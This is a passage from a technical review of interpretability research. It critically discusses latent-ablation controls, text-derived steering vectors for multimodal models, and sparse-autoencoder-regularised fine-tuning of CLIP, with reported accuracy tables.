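The random control is also weak, because most latents are inactive on any given picture and setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing. A stricter control would remove random latents that are as active on these pictures as the selected ones. Removing random latents often left accuracy exactly at the baseline, which suggests that the researchers added the SAE's reconstruction error back, as in the second formula above.

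Under the strict condition, the best layers were 7 and 8 for hair colour and 2 for backgrounds. Under the relaxed condition, the best layer was 9 for hair colour and 5 for backgrounds. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse properties such as backgrounds separate best in earlier layers, before they mix with other information, and that localised properties such as hair separate best in later layers, but two datasets are too few to establish this pattern.

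### Steering with vectors learned from text

If a direction learned from text changes how an assistant answers questions about images, this suggests that images and text share something inside the language model. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, using two sizes of PaliGemma 2 and Idefics3, which is built on LLaMA-3.1-8B. They took all their directions from the text-only models these assistants are built on.

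They first added a text-trained dictionary's direction for "red" to the image tokens of a plain yellow-orange picture. As they increased the strength, the model's most probable colour changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. When they steered a green picture towards blue, the most probable colour passed through teal. The intermediate colours suggest that the vector combined with the colour information in the image tokens instead of just making the model write "red", although similar colour words probably have similar vectors too.

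The main experiments aimed to improve answers about spatial relations and counting. For each topic, Gan and colleagues wrote 20 sentences and marked a relevant word in each, such as "on" in "The cat is on the table". They compared three ways of turning these into a vector:

- The SAE method takes the latents most active on the marked words, has a language model discard irrelevant ones, and averages the remaining decoder directions.
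- Mean shift subtracts the average activation on the other words in the sentences from the average on the marked words.
- A linear probe is a classifier trained to separate the marked words from the others, and its weights supply the vector.

They chose the layer and strength for each vector using 500–600 questions from the CV-Bench benchmark, then tested on 150 others. Their baseline was the best of 30 prompts they wrote telling the model to pay attention to the topic.

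On spatial questions, the best SAE setting raised accuracy by 6.0 points for the smaller PaliGemma 2 and 4.7 for Idefics3, but did not raise it for the larger PaliGemma 2. Mean shift raised accuracy by 7.3 points for both the smaller PaliGemma 2 and Idefics3, and by 4.0 for the larger PaliGemma 2. The prompt lowered accuracy by 2 points for both PaliGemma 2 models and raised it by 2 for Idefics3. There were only 150 questions, so a 6-point gain means nine more correct answers.

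Gan and colleagues then used the same layers and strengths on five other datasets. The table gives the average gain in percentage points, with and without CLEVR, a set of counting questions about computer-generated shapes.

| Method | All five datasets | Without CLEVR |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| SAE | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Linear probe | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Prompting | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Text-derived vectors clearly beat prompting here, but the SAE isn't necessary. Subtracting two averages taken from 20 sentences worked better than using the SAE.

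The large gains on CLEVR may have little to do with counting. Idefics3's score rose from 59.8% to 88.0% with the SAE vector and to 94.0% with mean shift. Without steering, the model did worse on CLEVR than on Super-CLEVR, a harder version of the same task. Perhaps something about the CLEVR questions made it answer badly, and steering corrected that.

Gan and colleagues also found that a vector for attributes such as colour improved answers about spatial relations, so the effects are not entirely specific to the topic. They searched 16 layers and six strengths, and the best of those 96 settings might raise accuracy a little even for a random vector. Running the same search with random vectors would measure this, but they report no such comparison.

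Steering only the image tokens is the relevant test of shared concepts, because adding a vector to the text tokens might just change how the model processes the question. When only the image tokens were steered, the SAE vectors improved accuracy by 2.7, 0.0 and 4.7 points on spatial questions and by 2.7, 0.0 and 0.7 points on counting questions. The largest gain amounts to seven questions. The colour experiment is better evidence that a direction learned from text affects visual information.

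### Fine-tuning CLIP with an SAE

Researchers can also use latents to limit how training changes a model. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raises its accuracy there but tends to make it less reliable on other kinds of images. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with a TopK SAE trained on the original model's image representations. The SAE has 2,048 latents, with 16 active per image.

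Let $\Delta\mathbf{r}$ be the change that fine-tuning makes to an image's vector and $\Delta\mathbf{s}$ the resulting change in its latent activations. With $\mathbf{W}$ for the matrix of decoder directions, their method, SAE-FT, adds two penalties to the classification loss:

$$\lambda_1\big\|\Delta\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{W}\Delta\mathbf{s}\big\|^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k\,\text{newly active}}|s_k|$$

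The first penalises changes that the dictionary can't express. The second penalises activating latents that were inactive on this image before fine-tuning. Here $p$ is the number of latents. Training can therefore strengthen or weaken the latents already active on an image more easily than it can activate new ones. In one example, CLIP had misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner. After fine-tuning, the schooner latent was still active, but the pirate ship latent had become stronger. Once training ends, CLIP runs without the SAE.

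The table gives accuracy in percent for CLIP ViT-B/16. The last column averages the four ImageNet variants (V2, S, A and R) that Olson and colleagues also used. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models.

| Method | ImageNet | Four shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 64.4 |
| Penalty on $\lVert\Delta\mathbf{r}\rVert^2$ | 82.8 | 64.5 |
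| PCA penalty | 82.6 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 |

SAE-FT is much better than standard fine-tuning under these shifts, but so is a simple penalty on any change to the vector. The two methods differ by 0.1 points, which is no larger than the standard deviation between training runs. Morelli and colleagues call the gain over the simple penalty marginal and argue that SAE-FT's main advantage is control over which latents change. On average, 78% of latents remained in use after SAE-FT, compared with 67% under the simple penalty and 19% after standard fine-tuning, though SAE-FT directly rewards keeping them in use.

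The choice of SAE matters more than the choice between an SAE and a simpler penalty. With half or twice as many latents, or with 8 or 32 active instead of 16, average accuracy on the shifted datasets fell to between 60.7% and 62.4%. Morelli and colleagues did not adjust the penalty weights for these SAEs, so some of the drop may be avoidable.

SAE-FT had its clearest advantage over the simple penalty on iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. Its F1 score on the shifted test set was 38.1 (standard deviation 1.6), compared with 34.7 for the simple penalty and 35.6 for standard fine-tuning. CLIP scores only 11.0 there without fine-tuning, so the model has to change a lot to do well. The simple penalty discourages every change, while SAE-FT lets active latents change freely. Repeating the experiment with a random dictionary would show whether the directions that can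 change freely need to be learned ones.
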